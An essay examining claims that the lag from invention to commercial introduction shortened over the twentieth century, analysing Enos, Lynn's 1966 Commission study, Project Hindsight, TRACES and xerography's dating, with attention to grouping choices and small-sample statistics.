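# Did the time from invention to commercial introduction shorten over the twentieth century?

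## What the claim says and which years it counts

New products and processes usually reach the market some years after an inventor first shows that they can work. Since the 1960s, official bodies, economists and futurists have argued that this wait has been getting shorter, so that an invention of the 1950s took less time to reach the market than one of the 1900s. The US Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in 1964, and its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), was an early official source for the claim. It said that "the lag between discovery and commercial application has shortened". The idea is still in official use. The foreword to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, starts from a shared sense that the world is "spinning faster".

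The evidence has always been mixed. Using data up to the mid-1980s, a National Academies panel found no general rise in the rates of innovation or diffusion in *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*, though it allowed that single technologies such as office automation might be moving faster. The panel relied largely on patent counts and productivity growth, which are only loosely related to how long an individual invention took to reach the market.

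The length of the lag matters because people use it to forecast, as the Commission did. Its studies suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. It concluded that most of the discoveries that would matter to the economy by the mid-1970s were already in an identifiable stage of commercial development. That reasoning holds only if lags are long and fairly stable. If they shrink steadily, old cases are a poor guide to new technologies, and something still in the laboratory this year could be on sale well before a planner relying on the historical average would expect it.

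The same problem arises in climate policy. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) followed 13 technologies from invention to wide use, which took a median of 32 years and ranged from 20 to 69. At the median pace, a technology invented in 2018 would come into wide use in 2050.

### From scientific result to wide use

Writers on the subject distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Gruber and Marquis (1968), in *Research on the Human Factor in the Transfer of Technology*, call a new combination of technical elements an invention until someone uses it to meet a demand. That first use is the innovation, each later user's uptake is an adoption, and the adoptions together make up diffusion. Because "innovation" also has a looser everyday meaning, "commercial introduction" is the clearer name for the first sale of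 a product or the first use of a process in ordinary production.

Some inventions never reach commercial introduction. Gruber and Marquis mention a Bell Telephone Laboratories project on millimetre-wave transmission that made technical progress over 30 years, but the economic need for it did not appear. Such a project has no introduction date, so its lag can't be measured and the statistics leave it out.

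The start of commercial development and the arrival of the first competitor are also useful dates. The history of cracking in the oil industry includes nearly all of these dates. Refiners "crack" heavy oil by splitting its large molecules into the smaller ones that make up gasoline. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) traces the history of the process. Chemists had noticed cracking in the 1850s. In 1927 the French inventor Eugene Houdry first made motor gasoline from a heavy fraction using a catalyst. He sought funding in the early 1930s and founded a company with two oil firms, and the first commercial plant opened in 1936. A rival group led by Standard Oil (New Jersey) set out to develop a catalytic process that his patents didn't cover and had it running in 1942.

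| Interval | From | To | Catalytic cracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science to invention | Scientific result | Invention | 1850s to 1927, about 70 years |
| Incubation period | Discovery, once shown feasible | Start of commercial development | 1927 to the early 1930s |
| Commercial development period | Start of commercial development | Commercial introduction | Early 1930s to 1936 |
| Innovation lag | Invention | Commercial introduction | 1927 to 1936, 9 years |
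| Entry lag | Commercial introduction | First competing producer | 1936 to 1942, 6 years |
| Adoption lag | Invention | First use in a given country, or a stated level of use | 1927 to about 1960 at the latest, for near-total use |

The incubation period and the commercial development period add up to the innovation lag, provided that the study starts both clocks at the same demonstration of feasibility. The last row needs a caution because a family of processes spread widely, and the most successful of them were newer than the 1927 invention. By the time Enos wrote, catalytic cracking produced nearly all the gasoline that refiners made from heavy oil, but they were using continuous processes that had displaced Houdry's original design.

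The National Academies panel dated the invention of the transistor to 1947, when Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley produced a working model at the end of a research programme that Bell had begun in the late 1930s. It dated commercial introduction to 1954, when Texas Instruments brought out a silicon version. Development between those dates required new theory and new ways of purifying materials, and redesign continued long after the first sale. A typical connecting line on a chip narrowed from 30 micrometres in 1960 to about one micrometre by the mid-1980s. Enos said that in petroleum cracking, too, improvements after the first plant mattered as much as the innovations themselves.

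Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces this sequence to anthropologists of the late nineteenth century. They were debating whether similar tools and customs in distant societies came from independent invention or from borrowing, and they settled on a sequence in which invention comes first and diffusion follows. Economists began to use such sequences in the late 1940s. The sequence is still useful for arranging dates, but invention can continue after a product goes on sale.

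### One interval can shrink while another stands still

Evidence that one of these intervals shortened is not evidence that the others did. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the flat-panel LCD television took 5 years to go from invention to market and another 15 to reach wide use, which they defined as a fifth of the peak number in use. That second stage took 46 years for the car and 8 for the video cassette recorder. Changes that speed up laboratory work and engineering may not affect how quickly households replace their televisions.

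The Commission's own evidence shows that the intervals changed at different rates. Frank Lynn, who studied 20 innovations for it, found that the time from discovery to market kept falling after 1945. He also found that the rate of spread after introduction rose considerably between the early century and the interwar years, but only slightly after 1945. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found "only a slight and unclear tendency" towards faster spread.

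The steepest decline on record is in another interval, the time from a product's commercial introduction to the entry of later competitors. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured this interval for 46 products. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for the products of 1967–86. This measure excludes the time from invention to first sale, so the finding is compatible with an innovation lag that fell, rose or stayed the same.

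People who claim a general acceleration often switch from one interval to another without noticing. WIPO's foreword compares the telegraph, which was released in the 1840s and took decades to spread worldwide, with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within a month. The telegraph's interval ends when a technology has reached most of the world, while ChatGPT's ends when a single product has reached a certain number of people. Both start at release, so they leave out the years of research beforehand. WIPO's executive summary uses a more consistent measure, the average number of years that 139 countries took to adopt a technology, plotted by the year of its invention. By this measure the lags do fall. WIPO's press release describes a change "from adoption lags to real-time diffusion", with innovations now available to users almost at once across the world. WIPO may well be right about all of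 this, but none of these comparisons measures the time from invention to first sale.

### Two ways of sorting the same inventions

Once a study has settled on one interval and has both dates for every case, it must sort the cases into periods by either invention date or introduction date. Grouping by invention date takes everything invented in a period and measures how long each item took to reach the market. Grouping by introduction date takes everything that reached the market in a period and measures how much earlier each item had been invented.

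The choice can reverse the result. The six entries below, from Enos's list of products and processes in many industries, were chosen to make the contrast clear.

| Product | Invention | Commercial introduction | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent lamp | 1859 | 1938 | 79 |
| Cotton picker | 1889 | 1942 | 53 |
| Safety razor | 1895 | 1904 | 9 |
| Hardened fats | 1901 | 1909 | 8 |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 |
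| DDT | 1939 | 1942 | 3 |

When the inventions are grouped by invention date, the four from before 1910 have an average lag of 37 years and the two later ones average 7, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. When they are grouped by introduction date, the two that reached the market before 1920 average between 8 and 9 years and the four that arrived later average between 36 and 37, which looks like a dramatic slowdown. The trend reverses because the lamp and the cotton picker, which both had long lags, count as old inventions in the first grouping and as recent arrivals in the second.

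The contrast is milder with more cases, but it remains. Enos listed 35 products and processes, five of which are eighteenth-century spinning machines and steam engines. Among the other thirty, the average lag falls from 24 years for inventions of 1852–1912 to 8 years for inventions of 1918–45. When the same thirty are grouped by introduction date, the average barely falls, from 16 years for those introduced in 1897–1920 to 14 years for those introduced in 1928–53.

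Grouping by invention date and grouping by introduction date answer different questions, so neither is simply wrong. A forecaster who wants to know how long a new invention will take to reach the market needs the grouping by invention date. But its recent groups can include only inventions that have already been introduced, so they leave out the slow ones. Grouping by introduction date avoids that gap, but each group mixes inventions of very different ages, and its average depends on how many inventions earlier decades produced as well as on how quickly they were introduced.

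### Averages from a handful of cases

The mean of Enos's 35 lags is 13.6 years, but the median is 8. A few very long lags raise the mean, and 27 of the 35 products took less time than that. Removing the fluorescent lamp alone brings the mean below 12 years and leaves the median unchanged.

Enos had begun with the theory that if an innovation consists of many independent steps, each taking a random amount of time, the total time should follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. His larger sample did not fit this theory. Its standard deviation, which measures how far values scatter around their mean, was 16.3 years, more than the mean. Since no lag can be shorter than zero, a spread that wide implies a lopsided distribution with a long tail of slow cases.

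The median is the safer summary for data of this shape, and it shows little or no shortening in the thirty later cases. When the cases are grouped by invention date, the mean falls from 24 years to 8, but the median falls only from 8.5 years to 6.5. When they are grouped by introduction date, the median rises from 8 years to 8.5. Most of the apparent acceleration came from a few slow nineteenth-century inventions. However, the medians of two stages need not add up to the median of the whole process. Gross and colleagues found a median of 18 years for each of their two stages and 32 years for the whole.

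Lynn's groups are also small, because 20 innovations divided among three periods leaves only six or seven in each. The usual estimate of the chance error in a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. If lags vary as widely as they did in Enos's list, a mean of seven cases has a chance error of about 6 years (16.3 ÷ √7), and the difference between two such means has a chance error of nearly 9 years. A ten-year gap between two periods could then easily be due to chance. Even this estimate is a little generous to small samples, because the formula works best with symmetrical data. For example, six products that each took 8 years have a mean of 8, but including the fluorescent lamp as a seventh raises the mean to 18.

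### Questions to put to any study

The lag a study reports depends on which two dates it uses. Enos measured from the earliest conception of a product in substantially its commercial form to its first commercial application or sale. Gross and colleagues warn that the literature has no agreed quantitative definitions of invention, market introduction or wide use, so two studies of "the lag" may have measured different intervals.

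The reader also needs to know how the author chose the cases, whether the author grouped them by year of invention or year of introduction, and when the study ended. Enos chose his cases for "ease of access" to their dates and said this could introduce bias. All of them had reached the market. Some summaries of this research don't say how the cases were grouped. The newest source behind Enos's list dates from 1958, so an invention from 1941 could appear on it with a lag of at most 17 years, while one from 1859 could appear with a lag of 79.

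## Choosing the start and end dates

Xerography, the dry copying process behind the office photocopier, took from 7 to 22 years to reach the market, depending on which events a historian counts as the invention and the introduction. Anyone who studies innovation lags has to make that choice for every case, even when, as here, nobody seriously disputes the dates of the events.

### Xerography's six possible lags

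Chester Carlson, a New York patent attorney, filed a patent application in October 1937 that set out the principles of his copying process, although he hadn't yet made it work. According to Xerox's *The Story of Xerography*, he and his assistant, Otto Kornei, made the first image on 22 October 1938, using light and powder to copy writing from a glass slide onto a sulphur-coated plate. Carlson filed another application in April 1939, and the Patent Office granted it in October 1942.

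More than twenty companies turned him down before the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, agreed to develop the process in 1944. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper that later became Xerox, took a licence in 1947 and brought out its first machine, the Model A, in 1949. Myers, in *Xerography*, remembers learning the process on a Model A as a new Xerox employee. The operator did every step by hand, and a skilled operator could make a copy every four minutes. The machine was a modest success, partly because offices used it to make paper masters for small printing presses. The company unveiled the 914 in 1959. It made seven copies a minute at the press of a button, and sales rose rapidly.

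| Start date | To the first machine on the market, 1949 | To the first convenient office copier, 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| First patent application, 1937 | 12 years | 22 years |
| First image, 1938 | 11 years | 21 years |
| Patent granted, 1942 | 7 years | 17 years |

The lag from the first demonstration to the first sale is 11 years. The end date matters more here than the start date, because using the later machine adds ten years, while changing the start date shifts the lag by five at most. The 914 itself has two possible dates. In-plant Impressions' *Xerography Turns 75* puts the first delivery on 1 March 1960, which would add a year to the lags in the right-hand column. A table in *How Is Science Done?* gives xerography a lag of 15 years, from 1935 to 1950, but neither year appears in the grid.

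### Where to start the clock and where to stop it

A historian could start earlier than 1937, with the underlying science. Carlson had read about the Hungarian physicist Paul Selenyi's experiments with electrostatic images, and he knew that light makes some materials conduct electricity better. Starting from the science suits inventions that would have been impossible without it, but one theory can underlie a huge number of inventions. If a study dated every radio device from Maxwell's equations, the lags would grow decade by decade, because the devices kept arriving later while the start date stayed the same.

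The first laboratory demonstration fits the usual meaning of invention, but using it as the start date means deciding how much has to work. Carlson's 1938 image was a few characters in powder, and the first apparatus he built never worked well.

Patent dates are attractive for a large sample because officials recorded them at the time. But an inventor can file before the invention works, as Carlson did, and the grant date depends partly on how quickly the patent office processes the application. Carlson waited three and a half years for his patent.

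A working prototype is a better sign that a product will follow, but much of the difficult development may be over by the time one exists. Haloid demonstrated xerography to the Optical Society in October 1948, ten years to the day after the first image. Measured from that demonstration, the lag to the Model A is about one year.

A company's records usually show the first sale, and using that date doesn't require anyone to decide whether the product was any good. The first product may hardly matter, though. Someone interested in how offices changed would sensibly choose the 914 over the Model A. But people can identify the first successful product only in retrospect, and a recent invention may not have led to one yet. A study that uses the first successful product for old inventions and the only available product for new ones will find that lags have shortened even if they haven't.

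Mass sale or mass use is a still later end date. Myers reports that people made about 20 million copies a year worldwide in 1955, mostly typed carbon copies, and 9.5 billion in 1964. Using 1964 as the end date would make xerography's lag 26 years, but that figure would include the product's spread as well as its development.

The choice of start and end dates also affects forecasts. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), a planning study for solar power satellites, borrowed an average figure of 19 years for the time from "first conception to first realization". It allowed 19 years for four enabling technologies, such as better solar cells and a heavy-lift launcher, and then another 19 for the satellite itself, which put the start of operation at around 2015. Because the calculation uses the average twice, a dating rule that cut the average by five years would have brought the forecast forward by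 ten.

### Project Hindsight

The invention of a missile or a transport aircraft is harder to date than that of xerography, which had one inventor and an identifiable first image. In the 1960s the US Defense Department ran a large study, Project Hindsight, to find out how much its new weapons depended on recent research and who had paid for that research. The project issued interim findings in October 1966 and a final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969).

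Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, the C-141 transport aircraft and two naval mines. They compared each with its predecessor and listed the knowledge that was new. They traced each idea to its originator by asking its current user where it had come from, then interviewing that source, and so on. They documented 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

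The teams classed 91 percent of these events as technology and 9 percent as science. Chalmers Sherwin, who oversaw the project, and its director, Raymond Isenson, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They found that undirected science, meaning research without a practical problem in view, accounted for only 0.3 percent of the events, or about two out of 710. Directed basic research, in which scientists looked for new knowledge to solve an assigned problem, took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon. Some undirected research took 20 years or more, but that category has too few events to support a general estimate.

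This picture is due in large part to the project's rule on how far back to look. If the predecessor had used a technology in a cruder form, the teams traced it back only to when the predecessor was developed, generally after 1945. If the technology was new, they went back to about 1945. For science, they relaxed the limit and accepted some events from as early as 1935.

These limits capped the lags that the project could find. Development of the Hound Dog missile began in 1956, so a technology event could be at most about 11 years old by then and a scientific one about 21. For the C-141, with a 1961 contract, the maximums were about 16 and 26 years. A median of nine years is believable for research aimed at a known problem, but a study with these limits could not have found a median of 40.

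The same rule affects another of the project's best-known results. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* reported that only 10 percent of the innovations behind a new system existed when engineers designed its predecessor, 10 to 20 years before. That figure partly reflects how quickly military technology changed, and partly the instruction that teams stop at the predecessor whenever it already contained an earlier version of the same technology.

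Hindsight also shows why it is hard to choose a single invention date. In almost every system, no single advance accounted for much of the improvement. Turning the Minuteman I missile into the Minuteman II took about 50 technological advances, and 60 percent of them came after development had started. A historian could date the Minuteman II from its oldest component, its newest component or its development contract, and each choice would give a different lag.

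### TRACES

In response, the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in American universities, commissioned its own study from researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping molecules). The researchers divided the events behind each innovation into "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge; mission-oriented research, done with an application in mind; and development. They set no 20-year limit on how far back they looked.

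Their findings were almost the reverse of the Pentagon's. About 70 percent of the events were nonmission research. Of these, 30 percent had happened at least 30 years before the innovation, and 70 percent at least 20 years before. For mission-oriented research, the shares were 22 and 38 percent.

These percentages allow an estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from the look-back rule. If TRACES had found 100 events, 70 of them nonmission, a 20-year limit would leave only 21 of the nonmission events. If the other 30 were all mission-oriented, about 19 of them would remain, and the nonmission share would fall from 70 percent to a little over half. Development events come late, so including them would lower the share slightly further.

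So the look-back rule can account for most of the difference in timing, but it can't fully explain the gap between 70 percent and 0.3 percent. The rest must come from other differences between the studies. One examined improvements to existing weapons, and the other new civilian technologies. The TRACES teams each classified their own events, and "nonmission" depends on what a researcher had in mind decades earlier. Each agency's stake in the answer probably mattered too. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its own research programme was worth the money, while the science foundation needed to justify research with no stated application.

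The Pentagon's charts give some support to the shorter window. Events generally become fewer going back towards the 1940s, which suggests that the limit didn't exclude a large amount of earlier technology. But the teams relied heavily on people's memories and files, and often stopped at the predecessor, so they were likely to find fewer early events anyway. Isenson himself accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more, and wrote that none of the scientific events would have been possible without the great theories of physics.

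### Why old inventions acquire early start dates

Historians have had longer to look for the precursors of old technologies than of new ones. When they find an earlier experiment or sketch, the start date can move back, while the date of the first sale usually stays the same. This effect, hindsight dating (unrelated to the Pentagon's Project Hindsight), lengthens the measured lag more for older technologies than for recent ones.

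The table in *How Is Science Done?* counts photography from 1782, 56 years before its "realization", but the instant camera from 1945, only two years before its own. An author could just as well have traced the instant camera back through a century of photographic chemistry.

Precursors are also hard to recognise until the invention exists. The Pentagon's investigators worked backwards from finished weapons because the people who contribute basic knowledge seldom know about many of its later uses. An experiment from last year may turn out to be the first step towards a product of 2050, but nobody can identify it as such yet.

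The bias isn't always in the same direction. Records disappear and witnesses die, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering noted that its teams covered a system more fully when they could reach the people involved. For an obscure old process, the surviving evidence may begin with the patent. But lists of innovations favour famous inventions, which attract historians who may find earlier evidence.

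### One rule for every period

The lag a study measures is the true lag plus any error in its dates, so a dating rule distorts the trend only if that error changes from one period to the next. If a rule dates every invention three years too early, the average lag rises by three years in every period and the difference between periods stays the same.

A study without a fixed rule for choosing dates can easily show a decline in the lag that didn't happen. Suppose an early invention and a late one both had histories exactly like xerography's. If a researcher counts the early one from the first patent application to the first successful product, and the late one from the patent grant to the first sale, the lag appears to fall from 22 years to 7.

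Researchers can keep the dates comparable by writing down the rule for choosing them before collecting any, and applying it to every case in every period. The rule must also name an event whose date later research is unlikely to change. "The earliest known precursor" is a poor choice even when applied consistently, because historians have had longer to search for precursors of older inventions. "The first working demonstration" is better, though historians can argue about what counted as working. A patent filing date is harder to revise, but patenting habits may have changed over the century, and some inventors never file.

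Each rule has its own weakness, so the author should recalculate the trend under a second one, for example by measuring from the first patent filing instead of the first demonstration, with the first sale still as the end date. If lags fall by a similar amount under both rules, the choice of start date is unlikely to be the cause. If they fall under only one, the author has to explain why before claiming that inventions reached the market faster.

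## The 1966 finding that every step had accelerated

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress relied mainly on Frank Lynn's study of 20 innovations when it wrote that discoveries were reaching the market sooner. Lynn concluded that every step between a discovery and its widespread use had become faster since early in the century. The times he reported do fall steeply, but nearly all of the drop in the time from discovery to first sale comes from a shorter wait before anyone starts commercial development.

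### Why Congress asked about the pace of change

Congress was mainly worried about jobs. US unemployment was about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and it stayed higher in each later economic upswing than in the one before. Some people blamed automation, and a few feared that machines would eventually do nearly all paid work. In July 1963 Senator Jacob Javits and several colleagues proposed a presidential commission to report on "the recent and prospective pace of technological change" and its effects on productivity and on particular groups of workers. Their resolution is reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), a volume of hearings. A competing bill that November focused on how new technology could meet the needs of communities.

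The White House took up the idea the following spring. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Johnson (1964) warned of "dislocations, loss of jobs, and the spectre of poverty" and recommended a commission to study current and future trends in technology. The Act he signed in August 1964 combined the various aims. The first task it listed was to assess the past effects of technological change and its "current and prospective role and pace".

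The pace mattered because a sudden acceleration could have explained the unemployment, and would have meant that more of it was coming. The Commission rejected that explanation and argued that there were too few jobs because, in the late 1950s, productivity and the labour force had grown faster than usual while demand for goods and services had grown more slowly. By the time it reported in February 1966, tax cuts and other measures had helped bring unemployment down from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent.

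Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera. Thomas Watson of IBM was also a member, but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The members had about a year and could find no direct way to measure the rate of technological change, so they used two indirect measures, the growth of output per hour of work and the time that individual innovations took to develop and spread. For the second they turned to Lynn and to the economist Edwin Mansfield.

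### What Lynn measured

Lynn (1966), in *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology*, split the time before commercial introduction into two parts. The first, incubation, ran from the basic discovery, and the proof that it was technically feasible, to the start of commercial development. He dated that start to when someone recognised the commercial potential and committed money to a fairly definite commercial goal. Librarians have indexed the study under electronics, plastics, aluminium, titanium, magnesium, food and pharmaceuticals, among other headings, so it seems to have covered a wide range of industries, including several new materials.

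The Commission printed his averages in its main report, first by period and then by type of market and source of development funds.

| Group | Incubation period (years) | Commercial development (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Consumer market | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industrial market | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Private development funds | 24 | 7 | 31 |
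| Federal development funds | 12 | 7 | 19 |

The total fell by 23 years between the first period and the last, and incubation accounts for 21 of those years. Commercial development rose from 7 years to 8 between the first two periods, then fell to 5 in the last. The Commission left out the 8 in its text and reported a decrease "from about 7 years to about 5 years". Lynn's statement that every step had accelerated is therefore true of development only if one compares the first period with the last.

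During incubation, as PRC summarised Lynn's scheme, little or nothing concrete happens, because the invention works but other elements are missing and nobody can yet see how to make money from it. A fall in incubation from 30 years to 9 could mean that the missing elements arrived sooner, or that companies became better at spotting promising inventions. It doesn't mean that engineers turned a promising invention into a product much faster. On Lynn's figures, development, which starts once a company has committed money to a product, shortened by only about two years between the turn of the century and 1950.

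The start of the incubation period is also the hardest date to fix. Lynn defined it by two events, a basic discovery and the establishment of technical feasibility, which can be years apart. Development in the first group began between 1885 and 1919, so with an average incubation of 30 years, the typical start was between the 1850s and the 1880s. Historians had had about a century to find early precursors of those innovations, but only a few decades for the postwar ones. Some of the fall in incubation time could therefore come from dating the starts in hindsight.

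The boundary between the two steps is also a matter of judgement, as xerography shows, whether or not it was among Lynn's 20 cases. Carlson made his first image in 1938, Battelle agreed to develop the process in 1944, and the first machine went on sale in 1949. If Battelle's agreement counts as the start of commercial development, incubation took 6 years and development 5. But Battelle was a research institute, and a stricter definition might require a company with a product in mind. Haloid took its licence in 1947, which would make incubation 9 years and development 2. The total is 11 years either way, but using the later date would move xerography from the interwar group to the postwar group.

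### Three periods of very different lengths

That example assumes that Lynn sorted his innovations by the year commercial development began, and he very probably did. PRC describes his list as giving that year for each innovation, and the first period opens in 1885, the year of the earliest start. If so, his grouping differed from the usual ones, which are by invention date or introduction date. Incubation came before the date he sorted by and development came after it, so the closing date of the study would affect the two steps differently.

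The label on the last group, 1945–64, is misleading. According to a footnote to the table, commercial development of all 20 innovations had started by 1950. The innovations are grouped by that date, so the last group covers only the five or six years from 1945. The Commission took the results to "confirm the common belief that things happen faster nowadays", but the newest projects in the sample had begun about 15 years before it reported.

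The years 1945–50 are also a poor sample of the postwar decades, because companies were then free to take up ideas that the war had held back. With an average incubation of 9 years, a typical innovation in the last group had been shown to work between about 1936 and 1941, so its incubation spanned the Second World War. The war may have delayed some civilian projects and sped up others through military funding.

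### How many cases are behind each average

The Commission didn't print the number of innovations in each group, but one can estimate it from the overall averages, which PRC gives as 19 years for incubation and 7 for commercial development. Because these averages are rounded, the estimates may differ from the actual counts in Lynn's list.

The 20 innovations had an average incubation of 19 years. If the three periods had seven, seven and six cases, the average would be 18.8 years ((7 × 30 + 7 × 16 + 6 × 9) / 20). The same split gives an average development time of 6.75 years, which rounds to the reported 7. But a split of six, ten and four fits equally well, with averages of 18.8 and 7.1 years. The postwar figures could therefore come from four innovations or fewer.

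The other splits are more certain. About 12 of the innovations must have been for consumers and 8 for industry, since 12 × 13 + 8 × 28 is exactly 380. By the same method, private companies paid for the development of 11 or 12 of them and the federal government for the other 8 or 9.

A few slow cases can dominate the averages of such small groups. Suppose the first group had seven innovations, and five of them averaged 16 years of incubation, the same as the interwar group. Two others at 65 years each would raise the group's average to 30. Enos had three lags of more than 50 years among his early inventions, for the fluorescent lamp, the cotton picker and the gyro-compass (1852 to 1908). PRC noted that Lynn's individual figures varied widely, "particularly in the incubation period", which is where nearly all of the decline occurred. A median for each period would show whether the typical innovation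 had sped up or the early group just contained a couple of very slow ones, but the Commission printed only means.

The fall of 23 years from the first period to the last is less likely to be due to chance than the separate falls of 13 and 10 years between neighbouring periods. If Lynn's lags varied as much as Enos's did, the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 9 years. Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than twice the standard error as unlikely to be due to chance, and only the 23-year fall exceeds that threshold of about 18 years.

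Even the result for the whole fall assumes a standard deviation that may be too small. Lynn's innovations took 26 years on average, nearly twice as long as Enos's, and slower processes tend to vary more. If their standard deviation was also twice as large, the chance error rises to 18 years, and the fall of 23 years is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein 1977), a defence of patents by a licensing director at Monsanto, cites another small sample, a Battelle study of nine innovations that found no evidence of shortening.

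### Consumer products and federal money

The Commission wrote that innovations for consumers were "developed and diffused nearly twice as fast" as innovations for industry. The totals of 20 years for consumer products and 34 for industrial ones roughly support this for the time before introduction. The whole difference came from incubation, which was 15 years shorter for consumer products, while their commercial development took a year longer. Perhaps the commercial use of a consumer product is easier to see, or perhaps industrial innovations more often had to wait for other technologies, but the averages alone can't show which. Because of this difference, a change in the mix of consumer and industrial cases between periods could move the overall trend.

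Innovations developed with federal funding reached the market 12 years sooner than privately funded ones. Again, the whole difference was in incubation, since development took 7 years in both groups. Federal money may therefore get the engineering started earlier without speeding it up.

The timing of the cases could also produce this result. The federal government spent far more on research during and after the Second World War than before it, so the federally funded innovations probably came mostly from the later periods, when Lynn's incubation figures were lower anyway. In that case, the difference between periods and the difference between funding sources partly overlap, and either could be causing the other. Separating them would require comparing private and federal projects within each period, but with only 20 innovations, most of those groups would contain three or four cases.

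### Mansfield's evidence

In *Technological change*, Mansfield (1966) gave the Commission a second set of evidence, including data on 12 innovations that large firms had adopted in coal mining, steel, brewing and the railways, such as the by-product coke oven, the continuous mining machine, the high-speed bottle filler and the diesel locomotive. For each, he plotted the share of major firms that had adopted it against the year, beginning with the first firm to use it on any scale. The charts run from the 1890s to 1958. It took between 1 and 15 years after the first use for half the firms in the industry to follow.

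These curves measure how quickly an innovation spread after commercial introduction, so they are relevant only to the last part of Lynn's claim. They give that part little support, since Mansfield saw no clear speed-up. His sample was also small, but he followed adoption firm by firm in four industries, which tests spread more directly than comparing averages across unrelated products.

The Commission credited Mansfield with an average lag of about 14 years from invention to innovation, and said that his estimates were "not very different from Lynn's". This is true only of Lynn's postwar group, which also averaged 14 years. Many of Mansfield's innovations had their first users well before 1945, so Lynn's overall average of 26 years is a fairer comparison. Lynn's figure of 34 years for industrial innovations, more than twice Mansfield's, may be fairer still, because all of Mansfield's innovations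 were things that firms bought or built for their own production.

Lynn and Mansfield may have measured from different starting points. Lynn began with a basic discovery, which can come long before anyone has a particular machine in mind. The 14 years may also not have come from Mansfield's 12 innovations. Four years earlier, Enos had published an average of 13.6 years for his 35 products and processes, and Mansfield may have been passing on that figure, rounded up. The Commission attributes the 14 years to Mansfield's own sample, and the match could be a coincidence. But if the number came from Enos, the Commission's only new evidence on the lag before introduction was Lynn's 20 cases.

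An average of 14 years, whatever its source, also doesn't show a trend, because lags could have fallen, risen or stayed steady over the half century these innovations span and still produced that average.

### A faster pace but no sharp break

The Commission used this evidence more carefully than many who have since claimed a general acceleration. It opened its chapter on pace by calling the evidence an inadequate basis for "any sweeping pronouncements" about the speed of scientific and technological progress. It concluded broadly that the pace had increased in recent decades and might increase further, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next ten years. It added that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive" and wrote of the studies it had commissioned, "we endorse the findings of none".

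The Commission was less careful when it compared the lags with its productivity figures. Output per hour had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 percent a year between 1947 and 1965. Excluding farming, where productivity had risen especially fast, the postwar rate was 2.5 percent. The Commission called the shorter lags "quite consistent" with this faster growth. They are, but productivity can grow faster without any change in lags, and shorter lags don't necessarily raise growth for long.

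The productivity record gives Lynn's table little independent support, because a shorter lag does not permanently raise the number of inventions that reach the market each year. Suppose inventors produce ten useful inventions a year. Ten will reach the market each year whether the lag is 37 years or 14. More than ten arrive only while the lag is shrinking, as newer inventions catch up with older ones still on their way. Productivity growth also depends on how much each innovation improves production and how widely firms use it, and the prewar figures include the Depression.

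The members disagreed about how dramatic the change had been. Five of them, including Reuther and two other union leaders, signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. They pointed to a rise of more than 50 percent in the rate of productivity growth, a figure that includes farming. The engineer Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments thought the report too gloomy about technology. They described automation as a logical extension of 200 years of progress and "not a radical departure from past experience".

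The Commission also treated an average as a limit when it forecast that major discoveries "may wait as long as 14 years" for commercial use. Fourteen years was the mean for both Lynn's postwar group and the sample credited to Mansfield, so unless every innovation in a group took exactly that long, some took longer. The mean for all 20 of Lynn's innovations was 26 years. A planner who took 14 years as the longest likely wait would have expected some discoveries to reach the market, or fail, well before they were due.

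## What the larger studies of the 1970s found

Lynn's 20 innovations were too few to settle whether lags had shortened. In the mid-1970s two much longer lists appeared. The consulting firm Gellman Research Associates dated 500 postwar innovations and found that the average lag had fallen in the United States, risen in Britain and barely changed in France and West Germany. The German economist Gerhard Mensch listed innovations from the early nineteenth century onward and argued that the most important ones arrive in bunches, during depressions. Others drew on his list to describe innovation as a cycle that keeps speeding up.

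### Five hundred postwar innovations

Gellman did its study for the National Science Board's *Science Indicators 1974* (1975), a statistical report on American science. The firm started with 1,300 major innovations from the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. An international panel of experts rated them for technological, economic and social importance, and the firm studied the 500 rated highest. These include the laser, the oral contraceptive, the integrated circuit and the weather satellite. The board left out the few Canadian cases, leaving 492.

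All of the innovations reached the commercial market between 1953 and 1973. The board grouped them by introduction date, so the study's closing date didn't cut off long lags, and the longest in the sample was 81 years. The board measured each lag from the invention, which it defined as "the first conception" of the innovation, and warned that this date is often hard to fix. Some products had gone to government buyers first, so their lags may include years when they were already in use.

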